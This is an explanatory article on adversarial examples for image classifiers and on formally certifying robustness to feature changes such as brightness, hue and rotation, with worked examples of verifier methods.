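# Adversarial examples and certified robustness over neighborhoods defined by a feature function

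## What are adversarial examples, and why can testing not rule them out?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed in a way that should not matter but that makes a neural network classify it differently. A photograph of a car still shows a car when the picture gets a little darker or the paint turns from red to green, so a network that then classifies it as a fish has made a mistake. Researchers have known since about 2013 that image classifiers make such mistakes easily, and they have become good at finding them. Testing a network with attacks can reveal mistakes, but it cannot prove that there are none. Engineers who put networks into cars or planetary rovers would like proof that the network makes no mistakes over some stated set of changes. Such a proof is called a certificate, and the set of changed images it covers is a neighborhood of the original. Much of the work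 on certificates concerns tiny, independent changes to single pixels. Less work has been done on certifying neighborhoods in which a feature function changes the whole image along one meaningful direction, such as brightness, hue or rotation.

### Scores, margins and ε-balls

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the classification. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each color image is 32 by 32 pixels with three numbers per pixel, so the input is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, write the classifier as a function D: ℝᵈ → ℝᶜ, where d is the number of inputs and c is the number of classes.

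A neural network has layers of simple units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through an activation function. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). With weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, the inputs 0.6 and 0.4 give z = 0.3, so the unit outputs 0.3. The inputs 0.3 and 0.4 give z = −0.3, so it outputs 0. The graph of a ReLU is a straight line with one kink, and a network of ReLUs computes a function made of a very large number of flat pieces that meet at kinks.

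Whether a changed image x′ fools the network comes down to one number, the margin. It is the score of the original class y minus the highest score of any other class:

M(x′) = D_y(x′) − max_{j≠y} D_j(x′)

If the original was a cat and the scores are 4.1 for cat, 3.2 for dog and −1.0 for frog, the margin is 4.1 − 3.2 = 0.9. The classification stays the same as long as the margin is positive. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) state robustness as the condition that the smallest margin anywhere in the neighborhood is positive.

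The most common neighborhood is the ε-ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of the original. Distance can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, the ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ₁ norm is the sum of their absolute sizes. Brightening all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 in ℓ∞, about 5.5 in ℓ₂ and about 307 in ℓ₁. The usual choice is ℓ∞, which allows each pixel to change by up to ε regardless of how neighboring pixels change.

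ε has to be small for the claim to make sense. At ε = 0.5 every ℓ∞ ball contains the same uniformly gray picture, since no number between 0 and 1 is further than 0.5 from the middle, and nobody could demand that a blank gray square still count as a cat.

### The first attacks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label to x + r. They used a standard optimizer to balance keeping r small against making the network output the chosen label, and found a nearly invisible change that worked for every image they tried. They made AlexNet, a leading photo classifier of the time, label a handful of randomly chosen pictures as ostriches. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images.

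A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation and a much faster attack. If the margin were a purely linear function of the input, with one weight per input number, then shifting a number by ε in the direction that lowers the margin would lower it by ε times the size of that number's weight. Shifting all n numbers this way would lower the margin by εmn, where m is the average weight size. With n = 3,072, m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the fall is about 3.1, more than three times the cat's margin of 0.9, even though each number in the image changes by only 0.01.

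Deep networks are not linear, but over short distances they are close enough to it for the trick to carry over. The attacker computes the gradient of the network's error J with respect to the input, using the same backpropagation that training uses, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

A deep network from 2014 misclassified 89.4% of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after this single step with ε = 0.25 altered them. Its average confidence was 97.6%. Later gradient attacks take many smaller steps.

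### Changes that anyone can see

An attacker does not have to keep the change small. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, required only that a person still see the same object. They described each pixel by its hue (position on the color wheel), saturation (how colorful it is) and value (roughly, how bright it is). They then shifted the hue of all pixels by one random amount and the saturation by another, and left the value unchanged. They tried up to 1,000 such pairs of shifts per image, without using gradients. This reduced the accuracy of a VGG16 network on the CIFAR-10 test images from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of the images, the first pair was enough to cause a misclassification.

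Rotating and shifting an image can also make a network misclassify it. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. They tested 775 combinations per image and counted the network as correct only if it classified every version correctly. On ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, accuracy dropped from 76% to 31%.

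*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) describes two more elaborate attacks. The first uses a network that colors gray photographs, and adjusts the color hints the network receives until the classifier outputs a wrong class chosen by the attacker. The second blends in texture from another image, preferably one from the target class that already resembles the image being attacked. Both attacks made three ImageNet classifiers output the chosen class about 98 to 100% of the time. A cruder version with no limits on the colors turned a gray road blue, and the classifier labeled the image "tench", a fish, although the car was still clearly visible.

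All of these images lie far outside any small ε-ball. When a pure red pixel (1, 0, 0) becomes pure green (0, 1, 0), two of its three numbers change by 1, the largest possible change. A slight rotation moves every edge across a few pixels, and each pixel it crosses switches between light and dark. So robustness inside the ball need not help, and in these experiments it mostly did not. Hosseini and Poovendran tried their color shifts on a network that other researchers had trained to withstand small pixel changes, and its accuracy was 8.4%, barely better than a standard network's. On MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues found that such training reduced accuracy under rotation and translation from 26% to 1.2%.

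An adversarial example can be visibly altered, as long as the right answer stays the same. Invisibility was only a convenient way to guarantee this. If a red car is recolored green, people can easily see the difference, but the correct label is still "car". Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen explain that feature attacks may be visible because the assumption behind them is that neither people nor networks should misclassify an image on account of such a change. Bhattad and colleagues do complain that people easily spot the color-shifted images of Hosseini and Poovendran, and how natural such images look is a question for experiment. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate them, included that attack and used participants who were recruited online and screened for color blindness.

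That assumption is a human judgment made separately for each task. For example, hue is irrelevant to whether an object is a truck, but it matters for whether a traffic light permits driving.

### Testing by features in 2026

Those experiments used old networks. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu et al., 2026) tests more recent ones with a tool built around this kind of change. A tester writes down a requirement, for example that the car must not accelerate if a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 meters. The tester also lists features that should be irrelevant to the requirement, such as the color and type of that vehicle. An image-editing model then alters one feature at a time and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. When the network breaks the requirement, a second model compares the images before and after the edit and describes what changed. The tool groups those descriptions,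 and the most common ones become the features for the next, narrower round. One feature found this way was the color teal, which nobody had listed.

Mozumder and colleagues applied it to a driving network for a simulated town, an obstacle detector for an experimental NASA rover, and a network that marks big rocks in pictures from Mars. For each requirement, they started from 100 images that the network handled correctly and edited each one ten times per feature. When they changed only the color of the vehicle ahead to green, the driving network violated the requirement in 39.7% of tests. Changing the color to blue caused failures in 11.3% of tests, and changing the vehicle to a truck caused failures in 10.5%. Surprisingly, changing it to a green truck caused fewer failures (25.5%) than changing only the color to green. On average, 16.3% of the tests revealed a failure.

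Mozumder and colleagues had dropped most of the combinations of requirement and feature in which the first round found no failures, which raises that average. Some tests may also be invalid, because an edit can destroy the situation that the requirement is about. Automatic checks estimated that 93.4% of edited images preserved that situation, and after inspecting the worst cases themselves, Mozumder and colleagues think the true share is higher. Either way, a failure rate near 40% for green vehicles is too large to blame on bad edits.

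These are conventional perception networks, and the numbers do not transfer to large models that handle images and text together. Those models also encounter changes of shape, size and style in use, and *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to certify their robustness to such changes. The features that cause a network to fail seem to depend on its architecture and training. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that fully fine-tuned convolutional networks tend to rely on local cues, while transformers trained with weaker supervision rely on global ones, such as the surroundings.

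Mozumder and colleagues first tested the Mars network by varying the weather in general, and found no failures. They then tested three kinds of weather separately. Strong winds and sun glare again caused no failures, but with dust storms the network missed the rocks in 2.4% of tests. If they had stopped after the first round, they would not have found this problem.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

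A network is robust at x if it classifies every x′ in the neighborhood the same way as x. A single counterexample disproves robustness, but a thousand passing tests don't prove it, because an untested image could still be classified differently. Random testing can estimate how common failures are. If one edited image in a thousand fools the network, 1,000 independent tests miss the problem with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. But a low failure rate does not establish robustness, and the difference matters because an attacker does not draw images at random.

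Random tests are close to useless for finding adversarial examples in an ε-ball, because they almost never land in the small regions that contain them. Szegedy and colleagues made one of their digit networks fail on every image with an average change of 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as strong, never made the same network fail. The linear argument above explains the difference. In that example, the attack reduces the margin by 3.1 because all 3,072 shifts push it the same way. Shifts with random signs mostly cancel, and what remains grows with the square root of n, so they typically move the margin by only about 0.06.

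Over neighborhoods defined by features, a gradient attack can miss adversarial examples that random or grid search finds, so it is risky to trust any one method of attack. Engstrom and colleagues tried all three on the same CIFAR-10 network, whose normal accuracy was 92.6%. A gradient attack of 200 steps reduced accuracy to 62.7%, the worst of ten random settings of angle and shift reduced it to 20.1%, and a full grid search reduced it to 2.8%. Using only the gradient attack, the standard tool for ε-balls, would therefore have overstated the network's robustness more than twentyfold. Plots of the network's error against angle and shift showed many low peaks and flat stretches, and a gradient attack climbs the nearest peak and stays there. The angles that fool a network are also scattered, with safe angles in between.

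Mohapatra and colleagues explain why testing a grid of values cannot rule out adversarial examples, however fine the grid, even when only one feature varies. If an attacker tries rotation angles from 0 to 90 degrees in a million equal steps, and the network withstands both 30° and the next angle, 30.00009°, some angle between the two could still fool it. The angle is a real number, so there are always more values between any two that have been tested.

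The argument is logically valid, but how much it matters in practice depends on the margins. Every angle lies within 0.000045° of a point on that grid. If the margin is 1 at every grid point, it would have to fall by more than 22,000 per degree to reach zero between them, which would be very unusual for a network. If the margin is 0.001 at some points, a fall of about 22 per degree is enough, which is quite plausible. The grid also becomes coarser quickly as features are added. A million points spread over three features give only 100 values for each.

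Testing can prove robustness when a neighborhood contains few enough inputs to try them all. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that an image can be shifted by whole pixels in only a limited number of ways, and that a square patch can cover it in only a limited number of places. For images of the size they use, a computer can check every case in reasonable time, although the number of cases grows combinatorially when several such changes are combined. Brightness, hue and rotation vary continuously, so testing cannot cover every value. Proving robustness to these changes requires a bound on how far the margin can fall across a whole range of values, including those between the tested points, and more tests cannot supply one. Verifiers, which are programs that try to prove or refute robustness in a neighborhood, compute such bounds.

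## What does it mean to certify a neighborhood defined by a feature function?

To bound the margin over brighter versions of a photograph, we first have to specify exactly which images count. The feature function here is a formula that brightens the photograph by a chosen amount. Together with a limit on that amount, it defines the neighborhood.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen define a feature as a function f: ℝᵈ × ℝ → ℝᵈ that takes an image x and a number δ and returns the image changed by δ. They require f(x, 0) = x, so that a change of zero leaves the image alone. The feature neighborhood contains every image that f produces as δ runs from 0 up to a limit δ̄, which they call the diameter:

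I(x) = { f(x, δ) : 0 ≤ δ ≤ δ̄ }

The network D is robust in this neighborhood if the highest-scoring class at every point of I(x) is the same as at x. Since the image and the feature are fixed, the margin M(f(x, δ)) depends only on δ. A certificate proves that this margin is positive for every δ from 0 to δ̄.

With several features f₁, …, f_T, each has its own diameter and the changes happen one after another:

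I(x) = { f_T(… f₂(f₁(x, δ₁), δ₂) …, δ_T) : 0 ≤ δᵢ ≤ δ̄ᵢ for every i }

For brightness and contrast, the permitted settings (δ₁, δ₂) fill a rectangle. Separate certificates for brightness and contrast cover only the two edges where one of the changes is zero. An image that is both brighter and higher in contrast lies in the interior, so covering it requires a joint certificate.

Mohapatra and colleagues express the same idea slightly differently. Their function g(x, ε₁, …, ε_k) takes all k amounts at once, each from its own permitted set, and they measure the size of the whole change by a norm of the list (ε₁, …, ε_k). The ε-ball is the special case in which every number in the image has its own parameter, so that k = d and g(x, ε₁, …, ε_d) = x + (ε₁, …, ε_d). The norm of the list is then the ordinary distance between the original and changed images. A CIFAR-10 ball has 3,072 parameters, and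 a brightness neighborhood has one.

The choice of norm matters once there are two features. With a limit of 0.1, the ℓ∞ norm permits a brightness change of 0.1 together with a contrast change of 0.1. The ℓ₂ norm permits 0.1 of either alone, but only about 0.07 of each together. A norm also combines quantities in different units, and there is no natural way to convert degrees of rotation into units of brightness. Setting a separate diameter for each feature avoids that problem.

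### Feature functions for brightness and color

Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so most formulas end by cutting off whatever falls outside. Write clip(z) = min(1, max(0, z)). Brightness adds the same amount to every number in the image, and contrast multiplies every number by the same factor:

brightness: f(x, δ) = clip(x + δ)

contrast: f(x, δ) = clip((1 + δ) · x)

This version of contrast widens the gap between light and dark areas, but it also brightens the picture. At δ = 0.2, gray values of 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.24 and 0.72, so the gap and the average both grow from 0.4 to 0.48. A formula that stretched the values around a middle gray would leave the average roughly unchanged, and a certificate for one formula is not a certificate for the other.

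For the color features, Mohapatra and colleagues convert each pixel from red, green and blue (R, G, B) to hue h, saturation s and lightness l, change one of the three, and convert back. They measure hue from 0 to 6 around the color wheel instead of 0 to 360 degrees, with red at 0, green at 2 and blue at 4. Lightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

For hue, they compute the pixel's color strength d = (1 − |2l − 1|) · s and its lowest value m = l − d/2, neither of which depends on the shift. The new hue is h′ = (h + δ) mod 6, and the new pixel is

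(R′, G′, B′) = d · φ(h′) + m

where φ(h′) is the pure color at position h′ of the wheel: (1, 0, 0) at 0, (1, 1, 0) at 1, (0, 1, 0) at 2 and so on, with straight-line transitions in between. Take a muted red pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2). It has h = 0, s = 0.6 and l = 0.5, which gives d = 0.6 and m = 0.2. A shift of 0.5 turns it orange (0.8, 0.5, 0.2), a shift of 1 turns it yellow (0.8, 0.8, 0.2), and a shift of 2 turns it green (0.2, 0.8, 0.2).

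Saturation moves each color value toward or away from the pixel's lightness:

R′ = (R − l)/s · clip(s + δ) + l, and likewise for G and B

With δ = −0.3, the red pixel fades to (0.65, 0.35, 0.35), and with δ = −0.6 it becomes gray. A pixel that is already gray has R = l and s = 0, so the formula divides zero by zero. An implementation needs a special rule for such pixels, such as leaving them gray.

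For lightness, let l′ = clip(l + δ). Then

R′ = (R − l)/(1 − |2l − 1|) · (1 − |2l′ − 1|) + l′

and again the same for G and B, with a similar exception for pixels that start out pure black or white. At δ = 0.25 the red pixel becomes a pink (0.9, 0.6, 0.6). Brightness with the same δ gives (1, 0.45, 0.45), which is a different picture, although in ordinary speech both are "lighter".

A reported diameter means little without its formula, because other researchers use the same names for different formulas. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) multiplies saturation by a factor between 0.1 and 1.9, and gives hue as a fraction of the full circle. A hue shift of 0.5 there is half the circle, or 3 on the scale of Mohapatra and colleagues. A saturation factor of 1.9 raises a saturation of 0.2 to 0.38 and one of 0.5 to 0.95, whereas adding δ would raise both by the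 same amount.

### Rotation, interpolation and the missing corners

Rotation moves content between pixels, and the formula works backwards from the new image. For each pixel (i, j) of the rotated picture, with positions counted from the center, it computes the place in the original that lands there:

i′ = i cos θ − j sin θ, j′ = j cos θ + i sin θ

That place usually falls between pixels, so the new value has to be a blend of its neighbors. The most common blend is bilinear interpolation, which Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, use for aircraft landing systems that have to find the runway:

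x′(i, j) = Σ x(k, l) · max(0, 1 − |k − i′|) · max(0, 1 − |l − j′|)

The sum runs over all original pixels (k, l), but only those less than one pixel away in both directions contribute. Mohapatra and colleagues instead use straight-line distance, giving pixel (k, l) the weight max(0, 1 − √((k − i′)² + (l − j′)²)) and dividing by the sum of all the weights. Suppose (i′, j′) lies 0.3 of a pixel across and 0.3 down from a white pixel whose neighbors are black. Bilinear interpolation gives 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.49, and the distance-based rule gives about 0.54. The difference is tiny to the eye, but it means that two programs using different rules certify slightly different images when both certify "rotation by up to 10 degrees".

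Rotating a picture leaves empty corners that have to be filled. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, fill them with black by default, while Mohapatra and colleagues extend the border pixels outward. The fill can affect the result. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), which certifies networks against small camera movements, compares several fills on CIFAR-10 images for a camera that turns sideways. Fills that repeat parts of the image gave better robustness than stark borders, which make the picture look unlike the training data.

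### A curve through pixel space

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each of its numbers, and f(x, δ) traces a path through that space as δ grows. For brightness, the path is straight until some pixel value reaches 1 and stops increasing, at which point the path bends. For hue, the path has corners. The red pixel from before turns yellow while only its green value rises, then turns green while only its red value falls, and the path has a corner where the first change gives way to the second. Pixels with other hues reach their corners at other settings, so the path of a whole photograph has many corners. The path for rotation is the most irregular. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that a given pixel of the original contributes nothing to a given pixel of the rotated image at most angles, but its share can rise as high as 1 within a narrow range of angles.

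Two features trace a surface instead of a path. Either way, the set has far fewer dimensions than the space around it, but it can extend a long way through that space. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) describes this combination of few parameters and large pixel-space distances as typical of such attacks.

Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 0.3 moves it by an ℓ₂ distance of up to 16.6. An ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.03 contains only the first tenth of that path. A ball with ε = 0.3 would contain all of it, but also every image made by changing each pixel independently by up to 0.3, and most of those look like heavy static. Certifying the small ball therefore leaves most of the brightness path uncertified, and vice versa.

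### One-sided ranges, order and repetition

In Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's definition, δ starts at 0 and only increases, so a brightness diameter of 0.2 covers brighter images but no darker ones, even though "diameter" suggests a range on both sides of the original. Darkening needs its own range, for example through a second feature f(x, δ) = clip(x − δ). *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) instead lets the brightness shift b vary between −β and β, so β = 0.2 covers a range twice as wide. Hue doesn't need a second range because it repeats every 6 units. A shift of −1 gives the same colors as a shift of +5, and a one-sided range of 6 covers every hue.

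With more than one feature, the order of the changes matters. Start with a gray value of 0.5, add 0.1 of brightness and raise contrast by 20%:

brightness first: 1.2 · (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.72

contrast first: 1.2 · 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.70

Papers differ in whether they apply contrast or brightness first. Yang et al. and Mohapatra et al. apply contrast first, computing (1 + α) · x + β. Li et al. apply brightness first, computing eᵏ · (x + b), where eᵏ is the contrast factor.

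If brightness can increase by up to 0.1 and contrast by up to 20%, a certificate for "brightness, then contrast" also covers the other order, but a certificate for "contrast, then brightness" leaves some images out. Applying contrast first gives (1 + α) · x + β, which equals (1 + α) · (x + β/(1 + α)). Applying brightness first can therefore produce the same image with a shift of β/(1 + α), which is no larger than β. But brightness first can also produce 1.2 · x + 0.12, which contrast first cannot, because its brightness shift is at most 0.1.

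Papers on geometric changes also differ in when they interpolate. Yang and colleagues combine scaling, rotation and shearing into a single coordinate transformation and interpolate once at the end. *CC-Cert* (2021) rotates the image, interpolates, shifts the result and interpolates again, which blurs the image a second time.

Brightening an image by 0.1 twice is the same as brightening it once by 0.2, but raising its contrast by 10% twice is not the same as raising it once by 20%, because 1.1 · 1.1 is 1.21, not 1.2. Li and colleagues call a change resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter, and if the link between the parameters is smooth enough. A resolvable change is additive if that other parameter is the sum of the first two. Contrast becomes additive if we write the factor as eᵏ, because eᵏ · eʲ = eᵏ⁺ʲ. Brightness and contrast together are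 resolvable but not additive. Rotation is neither, because turning an image by 15 degrees twice interpolates twice and gives a slightly different picture from turning it once by 30.

A verifier can work through a neighborhood in pieces. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen describe each piece as a new neighborhood that starts at an already changed image, f(x, δₓ), and extends by a further δ. Their correctness proof assumes that the neighborhood of x up to δₓ and the neighborhood of f(x, δₓ) up to δ together make up the neighborhood of x up to δₓ + δ. This is true for brightness. For contrast in the form (1 + δ) · x, two steps of 0.1 end at 1.1 · 1.1 = 1.21 instead of 1.2, which is harmless because the pieces cover slightly more than they need to. If the feature lowers contrast, as in (1 − δ) · x, the same two steps end at 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81 instead of 0.80, so the proof doesn't cover the images between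 0.80 and 0.81.

The remedy is to state every piece as a range of parameters applied to the original image, for example "all f(x, δ) with δ between 0.1 and 0.2". Cohen and colleagues write rotation this way, with a minimum and maximum angle. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) uses labels such as Brightness([0, 0.25]) and Contrast([1, 1.5]). The contrast label gives the multiplying factor, so 1 means no change, rather than 0. Intervals also show whether darkening is included.

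### Bracketing the largest certifiable diameter

If a network is robust up to δ̄ = 0.2, it is also robust up to 0.1, because the smaller neighborhood lies inside the larger one. So each image and feature has a threshold δ*, the smallest change at which the margin is zero or negative, and the network is robust exactly when the diameter is below δ*. Mohapatra and colleagues want a verifier to find the largest diameter over which the smallest margin is still positive, which means getting as close to δ* as possible.

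For ε-balls, *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) assumes that such a threshold always exists, since a large enough ball contains some image of another class. A neighborhood defined by a feature may have no threshold. For example, a network that used only lightness would assign an image the same class at every hue. But increasing brightness turns every image pure white at δ = 1, so no image that the network classifies differently from pure white can be certified up to δ = 1.

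Nobody can usually compute δ* exactly, but two kinds of evidence enclose it. A proof that the network is robust up to δ_cert shows that the threshold lies higher. An adversarial example at δ_adv shows that it lies no higher than δ_adv:

δ_cert < δ* ≤ δ_adv

*Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) makes the same distinction for ε-balls. Complete verifiers, which always reach an answer if they have enough time, can compute the exact bound, while incomplete verifiers, which may stop without an answer, compute a certified lower bound below it.

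Mohapatra and colleagues report both ends of the bracket, with the upper end from a grid search. These are their averages for one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

| Feature | Certified up to | Nearest adversarial example found | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (full circle = 6) | 1.794 | 1.964 | 91% |
| Saturation | 0.389 | 0.404 | 96% |
| Lightness | 0.273 | 0.303 | 90% |
| Rotation | 10.65° | 30.81° | 35% |

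For the color features, the bracket is narrow, so the true threshold must be close to the certified value. For rotation, about 20 degrees remain undecided. The bracket alone doesn't determine whether the network is robust up to nearly 31 degrees and the proof method is too weak to show it, or whether the network fails at an angle the grid skipped, such as 12 degrees. The gap is much smaller on a network for MNIST digits, where the same method certified 46.24 degrees and the nearest failure found was at 51.42 degrees.

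For these figures, Mohapatra and colleagues tested 200 random images, each against one randomly chosen wrong class. A certificate against one wrong class shows that this class never overtakes the original within the certified range, but the range in which no wrong class does may be shorter. A finer grid could also find closer failures, which would lower the right-hand numbers but would not change the certified ones.

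Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen report the certified diameter as a percentage of δ_adv. For brightness on a small CIFAR-10 network, their tool VeeP, which chooses the pieces of the neighborhood to verify, reached 100% (after rounding) of an average δ_adv of 0.42. For hue on an ImageNet network, it reached 78% of 0.99. Each of these runs had a 90-minute limit, so longer runs might have certified more. If the grid search missed a closer adversarial example, the true percentage is higher than reported.

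The threshold δ* marks only the first failure. The network may well be right again beyond it, as Engstrom and colleagues found for rotation. A network that fails only at 5 degrees has the same δ* as one that fails at every angle from 5 degrees on.

With two features there is no single largest diameter, because allowing more change in one can mean allowing less in the other. In one run on an MNIST digit, with a target of 0.08 for both brightness and contrast, VeeP had at one stage proved a rectangle of 0.08 by 0.065. A different rectangle, with less brightness and more contrast, might be just as valid, and neither would contain the other. VeeP arrives at one rectangle by extending the features one at a time in a fixed order. Mohapatra and colleagues instead fix the contrast limit at 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 and report how much brightness change they can certify at each limit.

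### What the certificate literally says

A feature certificate means roughly that, for a given network and image x, the network assigns every image f(x, δ) with δ between a and b the same class as x. The formula f includes its clipping, interpolation and method of filling corners.

A certificate that the predicted class stays the same doesn't guarantee that the class is correct. If the network labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, and keeps that label at every brightness up to 0.2, the certificate is valid. Mohapatra and colleagues define robustness by the class the network predicts for the unchanged image, and their CIFAR-10 networks classified only 60 to 70% of the standard test images correctly. Cohen and colleagues assume that the network classifies the original image correctly. Yang and colleagues count an image as certified only if the network predicts the true label throughout the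 range. Their definition is the better one for reporting a percentage of certified images, because under Mohapatra and colleagues' definition a network that labeled every image a dog would score 100%.

The opposite problem arises when the correct class changes inside the neighborhood but the network's answer does not. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes such a case for an ε-ball. One network had a proven accuracy of at least 87% under any pixel changes up to ε = 0.4. In the paper's experiment, 100 images were altered within that limit to change what a person would see in them. The network kept the original label for 96, but people now labeled many of the images differently. The proof was correct, but the network was wrong on those images. A feature neighborhood can have the same problem if its range is too wide. A handwritten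 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so a certificate that the network answers "6" over that whole range would prove that it makes a mistake.

A certificate in the sense used here also covers just one image. Mozumder and colleagues quote a general definition of semantic robustness, in which the output must stay the same for every input and every feature in a set. Researchers usually repeat the proof for each image in a test set and report how many pass. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* does this for MNIST digits and a camera that turns sideways. As the permitted turn grows, the verified share drops from 76% to 57%, then 25%, then zero. These figures describe the test images, and a new picture from the camera is a new x that has no certificate until someone runs the verifier on it.

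## How does a verifier search for a proof, and what do its answers mean?

A verifier tries to find the smallest margin in the neighborhood, or at least a lower bound on it:

M* = min { M(f(x, δ)) : 0 ≤ δ ≤ δ̄ }

Any positive lower bound on the minimum, M*, is enough to prove robustness, so a verifier does not need to find M* exactly (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*). For example, if a verifier can show that M* is at least 0.1, the network is robust, whether M* is really 0.1 or 3.

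Verifiers usually compare the original class with one other class at a time. The cat score minus the dog score, for example, is a constant plus a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, which is easier to bound than a formula containing a maximum over all the other classes. De Palma (2026) formulates the task this way in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. A certificate for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, then needs nine positive lower bounds.

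### What the three answers mean

A verifier returns "robust" when its lower bound is positive. It returns "not robust" when it has found an image in the neighborhood that the network misclassifies, and anyone can check that answer by running the network on the image. If the lower bound is zero or negative and the verifier has found no misclassified image, it returns "unknown".

"Unknown" means that this attempt did not determine whether the network is robust. If the lower bound is −0.3, the true minimum could be −0.2, in which case the network fails somewhere in the neighborhood, or it could be 2, in which case the network is robust by a wide margin. A slower verifier might well return "robust" for the same network and neighborhood.

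*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) defines a proof method as sound if everything it proves is true, and as complete if it can prove everything that is true. A sound verifier never answers "robust" for a network that has an adversarial example in the neighborhood, although rounding errors can break this guarantee in practice. A complete verifier never answers "unknown" if it has enough time. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, because a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound.

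Some tools report only "safe" or "unsafe", which tends to cause confusion. Meng and colleagues point out that a sound verifier of this kind may report "unsafe" for a safe network, because it does so whenever its proof fails. The tool may even supply a counterexample, but from a simplified model of the network. An "unsafe" result therefore means only that the tool did not prove the network safe, until someone has run the real network on a real image and seen it fail.

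Completeness also depends on the time allowed. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) write the three answers as 1, −1 and 0. They note that a complete verifier never returns 0 in theory, but practical tools do when they reach their time limit. According to Meng and colleagues, a verifier can have only two of soundness, completeness and a reasonable running time. Recent verifiers for large networks mostly give up completeness.

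### A network small enough to solve exactly

An example with one pixel is enough to compare the methods. The original pixel is black, x = 0, and the feature brightens it to x′, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The network has three hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(2x′ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(1 − 2x′), h₃ = ReLU(2x′)

margin = 1.25 + h₁ − h₂ − h₃

For x′ at or below 0.5, h₁ is 0 and the margin is 1.25 − (1 − 2x′) − 2x′ = 0.25. For x′ at or above 0.5, h₂ is 0 and the margin is 1.25 + (2x′ − 1) − 2x′ = 0.25. The margin is 0.25 everywhere, so the network is robust.

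This calculation is a small example of an exact method. A ReLU is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its sum z. Once we fix which units are on, the network is linear, and finding its smallest margin over a neighborhood with flat sides is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The difficulty is that n units have 2ⁿ on/off patterns. The three units here have 2³ = 8, but only two of those patterns occur at more than one value of x′.

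One family of exact methods uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. An SMT solver takes a logical formula about numbers and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Here, the formula contains the network's equations, an either-or statement for each ReLU, and the claim that the margin is zero or negative. If no values satisfy the formula, the network is robust.

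Mixed-integer programming replaces each either-or statement with a variable d that must be 0 or 1. Meng and colleagues give the standard encoding of h = ReLU(z), with a constant K at least as large as any size z can reach:

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ z + K·d, h ≤ K·(1 − d)

With d = 0 these constraints force h = z, and with d = 1 they force h = 0. The solver looks for the smallest margin over all allowed values of the variables. To save time, it can first allow d to be a fraction, which quickly gives a lower bound on the margin, and then require d to be a whole number where necessary.

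Both methods are sound and complete, but they are slow. Salman and colleagues report that Reluplex, an early SMT-based verifier, could take several hours to find the smallest adversarial change for a network with five inputs and 300 units. Mixed-integer programming could handle medium-sized networks, but its running time depended heavily on how the network had been trained. Verifiers have improved a lot since then, but De Palma writes in 2026 that they still fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time.

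### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, argued in 2017 that deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed example, but a fast method for finding one would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Proving robustness means showing that no adversarial example exists.

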